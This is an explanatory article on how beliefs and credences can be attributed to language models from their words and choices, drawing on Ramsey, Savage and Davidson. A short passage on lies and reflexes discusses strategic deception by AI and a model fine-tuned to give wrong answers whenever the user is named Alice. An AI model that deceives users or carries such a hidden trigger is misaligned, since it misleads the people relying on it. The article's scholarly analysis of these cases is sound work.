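# Behavioural criteria for attributing beliefs and credences to AI systems

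## Belief, credence and the behaviour of language models

A behavioural criterion for belief is a rule for working out what someone or something believes from what it says and does. Philosophers devised such criteria for people and have long argued over whether they also apply to animals and machines. The question now matters in practice because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make assertions, give numerical estimates of their confidence and offer advice that people follow.

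Suppose a doctor asks a medical assistant built on such a model how likely it is that a drug is safe for a particular patient, and the assistant answers 0.9. In a second conversation, with the same patient notes, the doctor asks whether to prescribe the drug, and the assistant advises against it. Does it believe that the drug is safe? Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran a systematic version of this exchange. They asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition, then presented the same case in a new conversation and asked for a decision, so that the first answer could not influence the second.

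The doctor's two answers may be consistent, because a recommendation depends on how bad the harm would be as well as on how likely it is. Suppose the drug has a value of 1 unit to the patient if it is safe and −h units if it is not, and doing nothing has a value of 0. Prescribing then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × h, which is negative when h is greater than 9. An assistant that gives a dangerous reaction twenty times the weight of the benefit should therefore decline at 0.9, and should recommend the drug only if its probability of safety is above 20/21, or about 0.95.

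There are also less flattering explanations. The figure 0.9 may be a piece of text unconnected to anything else the model does, a possibility that Yamin and colleagues take seriously. The developers may have trained the assistant to avoid recommending drugs, in which case the refusal is no evidence of how safe it estimates the drug to be. Or the assistant may have reached different conclusions by reasoning differently in the two conversations. Some people will also suspect that a text generator has no opinion about drugs at all.

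### Belief, desire and credence

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses deliberately mundane examples, such as people believing that they have heads or that a mug is on the desk, because believing in this sense requires no reflection and implies no doubt. The thing believed is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can share the belief.

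A desire is also an attitude towards a proposition, the attitude of wanting it to be true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is beer in it. If she lacked either the belief or the desire, she would, other things being equal, stay where she is. A belief is mistaken when the world does not match it, as when someone believes there is beer in an empty fridge, but merely wishing there were beer in it is not a mistake.

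Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). One standard definition, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's work on measuring belief by bets, equates a person's credence with the highest price they would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. If Ana thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, her credence that it is open is 0.75, and she should pay up to 75 cents for such a ticket.

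A well-known puzzle about lotteries is a problem for the view that belief is just high credence. A woman with one ticket in a huge fair lottery has a credence of perhaps 0.9999 that she will lose. Many people still find it natural to say that she does not believe she will lose, because she regards the matter as open and so keeps the ticket. She does believe that her son is at school, though her credence in that is lower. Philosophers disagree about whether belief and credence are two attitudes or one. Even if the medical assistant sincerely reports a credence of 0.9 that the drug is safe, that leaves open whether it believes the drug is safe.

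Having a low credence differs from being a doubtful case of believing, though the two are easy to confuse. A forecaster with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow is in a definite state. She calls rain unlikely, turns down an even bet on it and revises the figure when clouds gather. A small child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor" with hardly any idea of what doctors do is an in-between case, with some of the dispositions typical of the belief but not others. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, developing an example of Daniel Dennett's, held that at some stage of the child's learning the best description is that the child "half" believes it. A credence of 0.5 would be the wrong description, because it implies that the child understands the claim and thinks it equally likely to be true or false, when the child may say the sentence with complete assurance. Similarly, if the medical assistant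 states 0.9 but acts in other conversations as though the figure were 0.2, and no plausible preferences reconcile the two, averaging them to 0.55 would misdescribe the assistant.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, which is a large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights on examples until the model performs its task well. The basic task is to continue text. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token that could come next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Given "To be or not to", it might put the highest probability on "be". Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It usually picks by sampling, which means choosing at random, weighted by these probabilities, so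 the same starting text can lead to different continuations.

The prompt is the text a user types in. The context is everything the model works from at a given moment, including the prompt, any instructions from the developer, the conversation so far and whatever the model has written. A new conversation normally starts with the same weights but a new context, so when the doctor asked the second question, the model had no trace of its earlier 0.9. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use "instance" to mean a model together with the particular text in its context. Chalmers and others have considered whether beliefs belong to the model, the instance or something else, such as the character the model plays.

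Training on a vast body of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training, called fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant. Developers first show it examples of good conversations and then reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning shapes how the assistant expresses confidence and which requests it refuses, so it can affect both of the doctor's answers without changing anything we would call an opinion about the drug.

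Two later additions, written reasoning and tool use, matter for belief. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also sampled, so it may lead to different numbers in different runs. Many models can also use tools. The model writes a command in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it out, for example by running a search or changing a file.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model merely predicts tokens and so believes nothing. The inference mistakes the token-prediction objective for a complete account of what the system does, and it leaves out fine-tuning, which optimises for other things. Their point removes a quick argument against belief but doesn't provide one in favour. Nor can credences be read directly off token probabilities.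 A model that gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a strong tendency to write "yes", but it takes further argument to show that the model has a particular degree of belief in a proposition.

### Words and choices

Verbal behaviour includes assertions ("the drug is safe") and reports of confidence ("0.9"). Non-verbal behaviour includes choices and actions. The difference matters when we judge what people believe. If a man says that the ice on a lake is thick enough to walk on but then goes the long way round, most onlookers will give more weight to what he did than to what he said.

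Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a purely conversational model offers no such contrast. It is easy to catch the model in a contradiction, but both halves are text, and it is unclear which, if either, should count as what the model really believes. Tools help somewhat. If a coding agent reports that a program is finished and then goes back to repair it, the repair bears on the report, even though it also began as a string of tokens.

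The assistant's advice against the drug falls somewhere between a report and a choice. There is a case for counting it as a choice because, although it is text, it selects one option over another and affects whether a patient takes the drug. But the same training on human conversation produced both the advice and the assistant's report, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of belief than agreement between what a person says and does.

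Inferring beliefs from choices also requires assumptions about desires. Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Someone watching an animal can usually assume its drives, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, and so infer its beliefs from its movements. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. When the assistant declines to recommend the drug, an observer knows the action but has to guess both the belief and the desire behind it.

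### Three views of what belief is

How much should behaviour count for in the first place? That depends on what a belief is, and there are three main views.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as rational. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say roughly that a system has certain attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. An interpreter considers the system's whole pattern of behaviour and applies what Donald Davidson called charity, the assumption that the subject is largely rational and has mostly true beliefs.

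Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as believers of it typically do. Someone who believes a drug is safe will tend to say so when asked, plan on that assumption and be surprised by a bad reaction. The evidence for a belief is what the subject does and would do across many situations. On liberal versions of the view, such as Eric Schwitzgebel's, it also includes what the subject would privately feel.

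Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role in thought and action. On this view, behaviour is an effect of belief, and internal states provide more direct evidence. In a language model, this evidence comes from the patterns of numbers that pass through the network, which researchers can read and alter to see whether the output changes.

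Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, thinks representationalism is probably the dominant view, although he favours dispositionalism. A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the disagreement. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His dispositions are entirely normal by human standards, but nobody knows what is inside his head. Interpretationists and dispositionalists can already say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist may well agree, but only by assuming that something suitable inside him produces the behaviour, and would have to withdraw the attribution if nothing did.

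Language models are a harder case than Rudolfo, because their behaviour is less uniform and their internal workings can be inspected. Even a clear finding about those workings would not settle whether a model has beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that models have representational states, but objects that such states need not be beliefs, since desires also represent things. On this account, belief is distinctive because its standard of correctness is truth. Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that language models have internal representations of the world. They consider the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

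Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, was more sceptical. He held that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it does not inhabit the world that human speakers share. He distinguished the bare model from the larger system around it, and allowed that it at least makes sense to speak of the larger system having beliefs. Agents that run programs and see the results differ much more from his simple example than the chatbots of 2022 did.

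### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets us set aside much of this dispute. A system has a quasi-belief that the drug is safe if an observer can interpret it as believing this, based on its behaviour and under a suitable scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists give the same condition for belief itself, but Chalmers uses it to define quasi-belief, so someone who rejects interpretationism can still accept that a system has quasi-beliefs.

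In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a study of how to assess AI systems for consciousness, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) value the notion of quasi-belief because it supports prediction and explanation. If an assistant quasi-believes that a certain solution is correct and quasi-desires to be helpful, one can expect it to offer that solution. They add that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a system that really believes from one that only behaves as if it did, and that this is a particular concern with language models. Developers trained these systems to reproduce the way people talk, so imitation is a rival explanation for any sign of belief they show. This is a serious problem for attributing belief but a much smaller one for attributing quasi-belief, because a good imitation of a believer can be interpreted as believing, however it came about.

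Perhaps that makes quasi-belief too easy to attribute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, observes that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' remarks back into questions, would seem to quasi-desire to know more about them. He feels that the difference between ELIZA and a modern model is more than one of degree. On Dennett's version of interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires only if its behaviour is hard to predict from its design and becomes much easier to predict once an observer assumes it is a rational agent. ELIZA fails this test because its rules fit on a few pages and predict its replies better than attributing curiosity to it would.

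Language models also differ in how well they pass such a test. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number from some of a model's answers about a case and used it to predict the model's other answers about that case. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones, so the notion being tested is not empty. Congdon also thinks that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. He may be right, but much of the evidence can be gathered first.

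### Lies, mistakes and reflexes

Some of the most important questions about AI systems cannot be stated without attributing beliefs to the systems. On a common definition, lying is stating something one believes to be false. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Suppose an assistant tells a doctor that a patient has a 0.9 probability of staying well, and the patient falls ill. The doctor sees the same figure whether the assistant's credence was 0.4 or 0.9, but in the first case the assistant misreported its view, and in the second it was honest but either unlucky or badly informed.

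Deception also needs a belief about the listener, and misleading behaviour can arise without one. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A useful test is to see what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical, since a dog that keeps whining regardless is probably acting from habit. Smith and colleagues also suspect habit in a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Its answers mislead Alice, but probably without any aim of making her believe anything in particular.

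Developers need the same distinctions to fix ordinary faults. Yamin and colleagues imagine a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may place a high priority on not bothering the patient. A developer who sees only the missing questions cannot tell whether to correct the agent's probabilities or its priorities.

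## Ramsey's method: degrees of belief measured from choices

The developer of that medical agent has one observation and two unknowns. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey addressed the same problem for people in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He showed how an observer could work out both unknowns from a person's choices alone, provided that the person chooses consistently and faces enough options.

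### Belief as a basis of action

Ramsey first considered, and rejected, measuring the strength of a belief by the feeling of conviction that comes with it, which a person could detect by looking inward. He objected that it is hard to put numbers on feelings. He also thought the view plainly false, because people often feel least about the things they are surest of. Someone crossing a room, for example, has no feeling of conviction that the floor will hold.

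Ramsey proposed instead that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Because it depends on what a person is prepared to do, the measure concerns how she would act, including in situations that never arise. For example, she can go for years without thinking about the shape of the earth, and her belief that it is round will still guide her if she plans a voyage.

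His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one of the two roads is probably the right one. He sets off along it and then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the shorter the detour he will make. Let r be the value to him of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of going d yards to ask. If he asks, and the stranger knows the way, he ends up with r − f(d). If he carries on with credence p that he is on the right road, his expected value is pr + (1 − p)w. At the greatest distance he would be willing to go, these are equal, which gives

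p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

Suppose the traveller values arriving at the right place 60 units more than arriving at the wrong one. If he would accept at most 15 units of inconvenience from a detour, his credence is 1 − 15/60, or 0.75. If he would accept only 3, it is 0.95. But a traveller who won't leave the road may be confident, have sore feet or be in no hurry to arrive. We can calculate his credence from the distance only if we already know f, r and w.

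### Building a scale of value

The traditional way to measure belief is to offer bets for money, as in the definition of credence by the price of a $1 ticket. Ramsey thought this method was sound in principle but inexact. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy gambling while others dislike it. The offer itself can also change the opinion being measured, since a stranger who is keen to bet on the next card may know something about the deck.

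Ramsey dealt with the first difficulty by replacing money with value itself. This requires a scale of value, and the natural way to build one is to see which gambles a person accepts at known probabilities. But the probabilities she assigns are what the observer is trying to find out. Ramsey avoided this circularity by identifying a credence of 1/2 without using any numbers.

The first step is to find an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth does not matter to the person for its own sake. More exactly, two possible worlds that differ only in whether the proposition is true always have the same value for her. "This coin will land heads" is neutral for most people, but "My team will win" is not neutral for a fan, who may value the same prize more if it comes with a victory.

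Suppose Mara prefers a weekend away to nothing. An observer offers her a choice between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives her the weekend if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the second swaps the prizes. If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first bet. If she is indifferent between them, her credence in heads is 1/2.

The second step uses the coin to compare differences in value. *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride, Marion and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for four outcomes. If a person is indifferent between "the first if heads, the fourth if tails" and "the second if heads, the third if tails", then the first exceeds the second in value by as much as the third exceeds the fourth. This follows because both gambles give each of their outcomes half weight, so the values of the first and fourth must add up to the same total as those of the second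 and third.

Suppose getting nothing has a value of 0 for Mara and the weekend has a value of 100. A guaranteed concert ticket is just as good to her as a coin toss between the weekend and nothing, so the ticket has a value of 50. A dinner is as good as a toss between the ticket and nothing, so its value is 25, and a coat is as good as a toss between the weekend and the ticket, so its value is 75. The observer can use more tosses to make the scale as fine as they like.

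The third step measures her credence in some other proposition p, for example that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper. If she is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives B if p is true and C if it is false, then

credence in p = (A − C)/(B − C).

Suppose she is indifferent between getting the coat for certain and a gamble that gives her the weekend if the Danube is longer and the dinner if it is not. Her credence that the Danube is longer is then (75 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 2/3. The choice of 0 and 100 does not affect this result. Doubling every value and adding 10 gives (160 − 60)/(210 − 60), which is also 2/3.

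The observer can check the result with other prizes, which should give the same credence. If Mara's credence is 2/3, she should value "the weekend if the Danube is longer, otherwise nothing" at about 67, and so choose the coat over this gamble and the gamble over the concert. If she does not, no single number describes her opinion about the rivers. The observer never asks her how confident she is, but she must understand the gambles. The method therefore cannot be applied to Ramsey's own example of a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar. Donald Davidson later extended the method to speakers whose words the observer does not yet understand.

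### Incoherent credences and sure loss

Ramsey proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, the credences his formula assigns her obey the laws of probability. He also remarked that if someone's credences break those laws, a cunning bettor could offer her a set of bets, each acceptable to her, on which she would lose whatever happened.

Tom, for instance, has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he spends $1.20 to receive $1. If both credences were 0.4, he would sell the same two tickets for 40 cents each, so he would receive 80 cents and pay out $1.

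The rule for adding probabilities works the same way. Suppose two horses are in a race that only one can win, and Tom has a credence of 0.3 in each but 0.8 that one of them will win. He pays 80 cents for a ticket on the pair and sells a ticket on each horse for 30 cents. If either horse wins, he owes the payout he receives on the pair to the holder of that horse's ticket, so he loses 20 cents whatever happens.

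Someone whose credences obey the laws of probability can't be sold a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. Each ticket she buys or sells at her own price has an expected value of zero according to her credences, and so does any collection of such tickets. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value.

The argument works better as a demonstration of inconsistency than as a warning about bookmakers, since Tom could protect himself by refusing to bet, and losing money is not obviously a defect in an opinion. The rain ticket and the dry ticket together guarantee a dollar, but Tom values that dollar at $1.20 when it is split between two tickets. However, the argument assumes that someone who would pay 60 cents for either ticket alone would also pay 60 cents for the second after buying the first.

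*Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, a paper on the logic of Ramsey's essay, distinguishes measuring degrees of belief from justifying the laws they obey, and partly blames Ramsey for later readers' confusion of the two. The distinction matters for Tom because Ramsey's full procedure works only on people whose preferences are coherent, so it cannot assign him a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Those figures come from the cruder method of pricing one ticket at a time.

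### Savage's representation theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage turned this approach into a general theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, revised from the 1954 edition), he objected to asking a person which of two events she thinks more probable, because her answer might have no connection with anything else she does. He preferred to offer her a choice. In his example, a man has two eggs, one brown and one white. An observer offers him a dollar if he picks an egg and it turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs in any event. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. Savage also allowed a halfway method, asking people what they would do, which he thought was a compromise for predicting behaviour but just right for people checking their own decisions for consistency.

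His theory has three ingredients. A state is a complete way the world might be. A consequence is anything that might happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state, so "bet on the brown egg" assigns a dollar to the states in which that egg is good. Savage then laid down conditions on her preferences among acts, and six of them carry most of the weight:

- She can rank any two acts, with ties allowed, and her rankings are transitive.
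- If two acts have the same consequences in some of the states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers. This is Savage's formal version of the sure-thing principle.
- Her ranking of consequences is the same whichever event she learns has happened, leaving aside events she treats as impossible.
- Which of two events she would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
- She prefers at least one consequence to another.
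- She can divide the possibilities into pieces as improbable as the observer likes.

Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, proves in detail that the first five conditions yield a consistent ordering of events from less to more probable. The proof relies heavily on the sure-thing principle. If Mara would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, she should still prefer rain when both bets also award the prize for some third event that excludes rain and snow. This is the comparative version of the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add.

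The sixth condition turns the ordering into numbers. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences, and Mara regards them as equally likely. Suppose she would rather stake a prize on rain than on a list of 716 sequences, but would rather stake it on a list of 717 than on rain. Her credence in rain then lies between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or about 0.7. More tosses narrow this range, and in the limit it shrinks to a single number.

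The result is a representation theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy the conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Utility is a numerical scale of value like Mara's. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. A seventh condition covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

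The theorem therefore gives a precise credence for every event, but some of that precision comes from the first condition, which requires a complete ranking of acts. Without a complete ranking, choices might only narrow a credence to a range. Savage considered allowing some pairs of acts to be incomparable, to account for real indecision, but guessed that this would be unproductive.

The theorem also requires many more preferences than anyone could observe. Savage's example is a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, offering him a shower or a beer no longer tests his original preference, because he already has the swim. The economist W. Allen Wallis suggested asking the man to rank all three, then drawing two at random and giving him the one he ranked higher. This solves the problem for three options, but Savage's acts include every possible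 assignment of consequences to states, which is too many to rank.

### The trade-off between belief and desire

The uniqueness claim also assumes that a consequence has the same value in every state. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent anyone for whom this is false. Without the assumption, choices fix only the product of probability and value in each state, so many different combinations of probabilities and values fit the same choices.

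For example, suppose the medical assistant can recommend a full dose of the drug, a low dose or nothing. One account of its behaviour gives it a credence of 0.9 that the drug is safe and a strong aversion to bad reactions. Another gives it a credence of 0.5 and a much weaker aversion.

| Option | Values if credence is 0.9 (safe; not safe) | Values if credence is 0.5 (safe; not safe) | Expected value on either account |
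| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full dose | 1; −20 | 1.8; −4 | −1.1 |
| Low dose | 0.6; −4 | 1.08; −0.8 | 0.14 |
| No drug | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0 |

On both accounts the assistant recommends the low dose and refuses the full one. Adding more options would not tell the two accounts apart. Any other credences can fit the same choices, provided they give some probability to every state the first ones do, if each value is multiplied by the old probability of its state divided by the new one. Here the multipliers are 1.8 where the drug is safe and 0.2 where it is not. The choices stay the same because every expected value does.

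Under Ramsey's method, we would respond by offering the assistant prizes unrelated to the drug. But the second account rescales the value of those prizes too, so that a dollar is worth nine times as much if the drug is safe as if it is dangerous. If the assistant were a person, we would rightly dismiss this account as absurd because we know what people want, even though it fits the choices. Anyone offering bets to a language model also has to assume that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the facts being bet on, but with far less evidence about what the model wants.

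Even for people, the assumption that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens is sometimes false. A homeowner might have a credence of 0.01 that her house will burn down this year, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it did. She should then pay up to about 2 cents for a ticket that pays $1 after a fire. An observer who overlooks her greater need for money after a fire will infer from that price that her credence is 0.02.

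Savage's third condition does not exclude this, because it requires only that she rank consequences the same way in every state. She can prefer two dollars to one whether or not the house burns, even if both are worth twice as much to her in a fire. Savage discussed a case in which the ranking seems to change. Someone going on a picnic would rather buy a bathing suit than a tennis racket, but would prefer the racket if the picnic turned out to be far from water. Savage replied that the real consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, rather than owning a racket, and that their ranking need not change. This saves the condition but creates a problem, because the theory also uses acts that have the same consequence in every state, and no act provides a refreshing swim at a picnic with no water.

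Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, found that preferences that fit the theorem also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that the person maximises expected utility. An assistant could have a degree of belief of 0.81 that the drug is safe and 0.01 that it is not, and weight each outcome by the square root of the corresponding degree of belief. The weights would be 0.9 and 0.1, so it would choose exactly as the first assistant does.

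Does it have a different psychology, or the same psychology on another scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit? *Realism and representations in decision theory* says anyone who regards credences as real has to answer this question. A change of scale seems a fair description of the square-root case, but it is a poor description of the difference between 0.9 and 0.5, where one assistant expects the drug to be safe and the other has no idea whether it is.

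### Risk and unstable preferences

Real people also break the conditions. The best-known case, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, uses a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $1 million on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. This violates the sure-thing principle, because the two choices differ only on tickets where both options pay the same. Kahneman and Tversky consistently found this pattern in experiments, as Meacham and Weisberg report.

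Ramsey's value scale can accommodate someone for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last, but not someone who dislikes risk itself. Suppose Mara values a coin toss between two prizes at only a quarter of the way from the worse prize to the better, so a toss between the weekend (100) and nothing (0) is worth 25 to her. An observer who somehow knew these values and assumed that she maximises expected value would infer that she has a credence of 0.25 in heads and, by the same reasoning, 0.25 in tails.

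Ramsey's full procedure does better because it reveals that the scale is wrong. Mara has no preference about which side of the coin carries the prize, so the coin passes the test for a credence of 1/2. The observer then assigns the concert a value of 50, the dinner 25 and the coat 75, although their real values to her are 25, 6.25 and 43.75. On the observer's scale, a toss between the coat and the dinner should be worth the same as the concert. To Mara the toss is worth about 16 and the concert 25, so she takes the concert. Her choice shows the observer that the scale has failed, but not whether she dislikes risk, misunderstood the offer or distrusts the coin.

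Preferences that change during the measurement are harder to detect. Suppose an observer finds in the morning that the coat is worth 75 to Mara, but the weather turns warm and by the afternoon it is worth only 50 to her. She then says the coat is as good as a bet that gives her the weekend if the Danube is longer and the dinner if it is not. Using the morning's values, the observer calculates her credence that the Danube is longer as 2/3, but it is actually (50 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 1/3.

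The way a choice is presented has a similar effect. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. An observer can always make these choices consistent by supposing that a bargain on groceries brings a special satisfaction. But if the observer may add a new desire whenever a choice doesn't fit, the choices no longer constrain the credences.

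### Real states or a summary of choices

Even when the numbers fit an agent's choices perfectly, there is still a question of what they describe. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two views. Mentalists hold that credences are real psychological states which, together with desires, cause and explain what an agent does. Behaviourists hold that credences are formal constructs that an observer derives from the agent's choices. For a behaviourist, "Mara has a credence of 2/3" describes a pattern in what she would choose, not a further state that produces the pattern.

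Ramsey's 1926 essay is closer to the mentalist side, since it calls degree of belief a causal property. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that no representation theorem can establish the mentalist claim. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless bank teller without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's credences and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still chooses to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him his old credences instead of the ones he now has.

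A behaviourist will deny that this is possible, asking what could make Moriarty's opinions Holmes's own if nothing Holmes would ever choose reflects them. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection adds a claim about how credences relate to preferences. They seem right that the theorem does not supply that claim. Whether it is true depends on what belief is, which is an old dispute. Holmes's choices are also only part of his behaviour, and the case does not specify what he would say or what would frighten him.

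If a subject has credences only when her choices satisfy the conditions, as the behaviourist reading holds, the experiments suggest that hardly anyone has them. Requiring only an approximate fit reduces this problem, although Meacham and Weisberg argue that rival theories of choice, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, fit human behaviour better. A machine's choices could easily satisfy the conditions more closely than ours do, and on this reading the machine would then have credences in a stricter sense than people do.

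Three simple programs make the same choices in every situation, including recommending the low dose and refusing the full one. The first stores a probability of 0.9 that the drug is safe and a value of −20 for a reaction to the full dose, and it multiplies probabilities by values to reach its recommendations. The second works the same way but stores 0.5 and −4, with its other values rescaled so that its choices stay the same. The third contains only a very long list of situations with a recommendation for each. A behaviourist has to treat all three alike, and can call their shared credence 0.9 only by adopting a convention about values. A mentalist can say that the third has no credence and that the first two have different credences, provided their stored numbers play the right part in producing the recommendations.

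Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to language models must mean them in the mentalist sense. These researchers usually rely on what models report and how often they repeat an answer, rather than on consistent choices. They also expect credences to help explain how a model works, which a summary of its choices could not do because a summary causes nothing. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences in this sense but find the evidence inconclusive.

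The behaviourist reading also removes the question of whether a model acts on its estimates, which developers and researchers such as Yamin and colleagues want to answer. If an agent's credences are by definition whichever ones make its choices maximise expected utility, then any agent that has credences acts on them perfectly. An agent can fail to act on its credences only if something other than those choices helps determine what its credences are.

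## Davidson's method: interpreting belief, meaning and desire together

Speech is the obvious other source of evidence, but it is evidence of belief only to someone who knows what the words mean. If the medical assistant keeps saying that a drug is safe, that seems to be evidence that it believes this, whatever it recommends. But if it uses "safe" to mean that a regulator has approved the drug, it can consistently call the drug safe and advise this patient against it. The philosopher Donald Davidson addressed this problem in his 1973 paper *Radical Interpretation*, and in 1980 he combined his answer with Ramsey's method.

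### Sentences held true

Davidson imagined an interpreter among speakers of an unknown language, without a dictionary or a bilingual guide. What a speaker says depends on both what she believes and what her words mean. If the interpreter knew either, he could work out the other, but at the start he knows neither.

The problem also arises between people who share a language. In an example Davidson published the following year, two people are watching boats. A ketch sails past, and one of them admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands, so he may have misjudged its position. Or he may use "yawl" for the boats that others call ketches. If the boat is close, the light is good and he says the same about every ketch, it is more reasonable to conclude that he uses the word differently.

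Davidson started from the idea that an interpreter can often recognise that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what the sentence means. His example is Kurt, a German speaker who holds "Es regnet" true when and only when it is raining near him. The interpreter finds the same pattern in other German speakers and concludes that an utterance of "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker.

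This conclusion needs an assumption, because the observations show only when people think the sentence is true. They would fit equally well if "Es regnet" meant "It is dry" and German speakers were always wrong about the weather. The interpreter uses charity to rule this out. He assumes that the speakers are mostly right about rain, which holds their beliefs fixed and lets him solve for the meaning. He can then find mistakes. If Kurt says "Es regnet" because a hidden garden sprinkler is wetting his window, the interpreter can attribute a false belief to him without changing the meaning assigned to the sentence.

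Speakers can produce any number of sentences, so no list of sentence meanings could be complete. Davidson wanted a finite theory, modelled on the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth. It would assign an object to each name and specify which things each predicate is true of. An interpreter could use these assignments to derive the conditions under which any sentence is true. A decision about how to interpret one word would then affect every sentence that contains it.

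### Holism and indeterminacy

Suppose the interpreter credits Kurt with the belief that it is raining, but Kurt denies that water is falling, expects the washing to dry and laughs at people with umbrellas. The attribution no longer explains anything, and the interpreter should look for another meaning for his words. Davidson held that nobody can have one belief without many related ones, and he used this holism to defend charity. Kurt can be wrong about rain on a particular day, or have a false theory of where it comes from, but if he were wrong about nearly everything to do with rain, there would be no reason to think his beliefs were about rain.

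Charity allows an interpreter to attribute errors that a speaker's situation explains, even if another interpretation would attribute fewer. If a wall hides a rabbit from a speaker, the interpreter should expect her not to know it is there. An interpretation that gave her words a peculiar meaning to make her right about the rabbit would be worse than one that left her ignorant of it.

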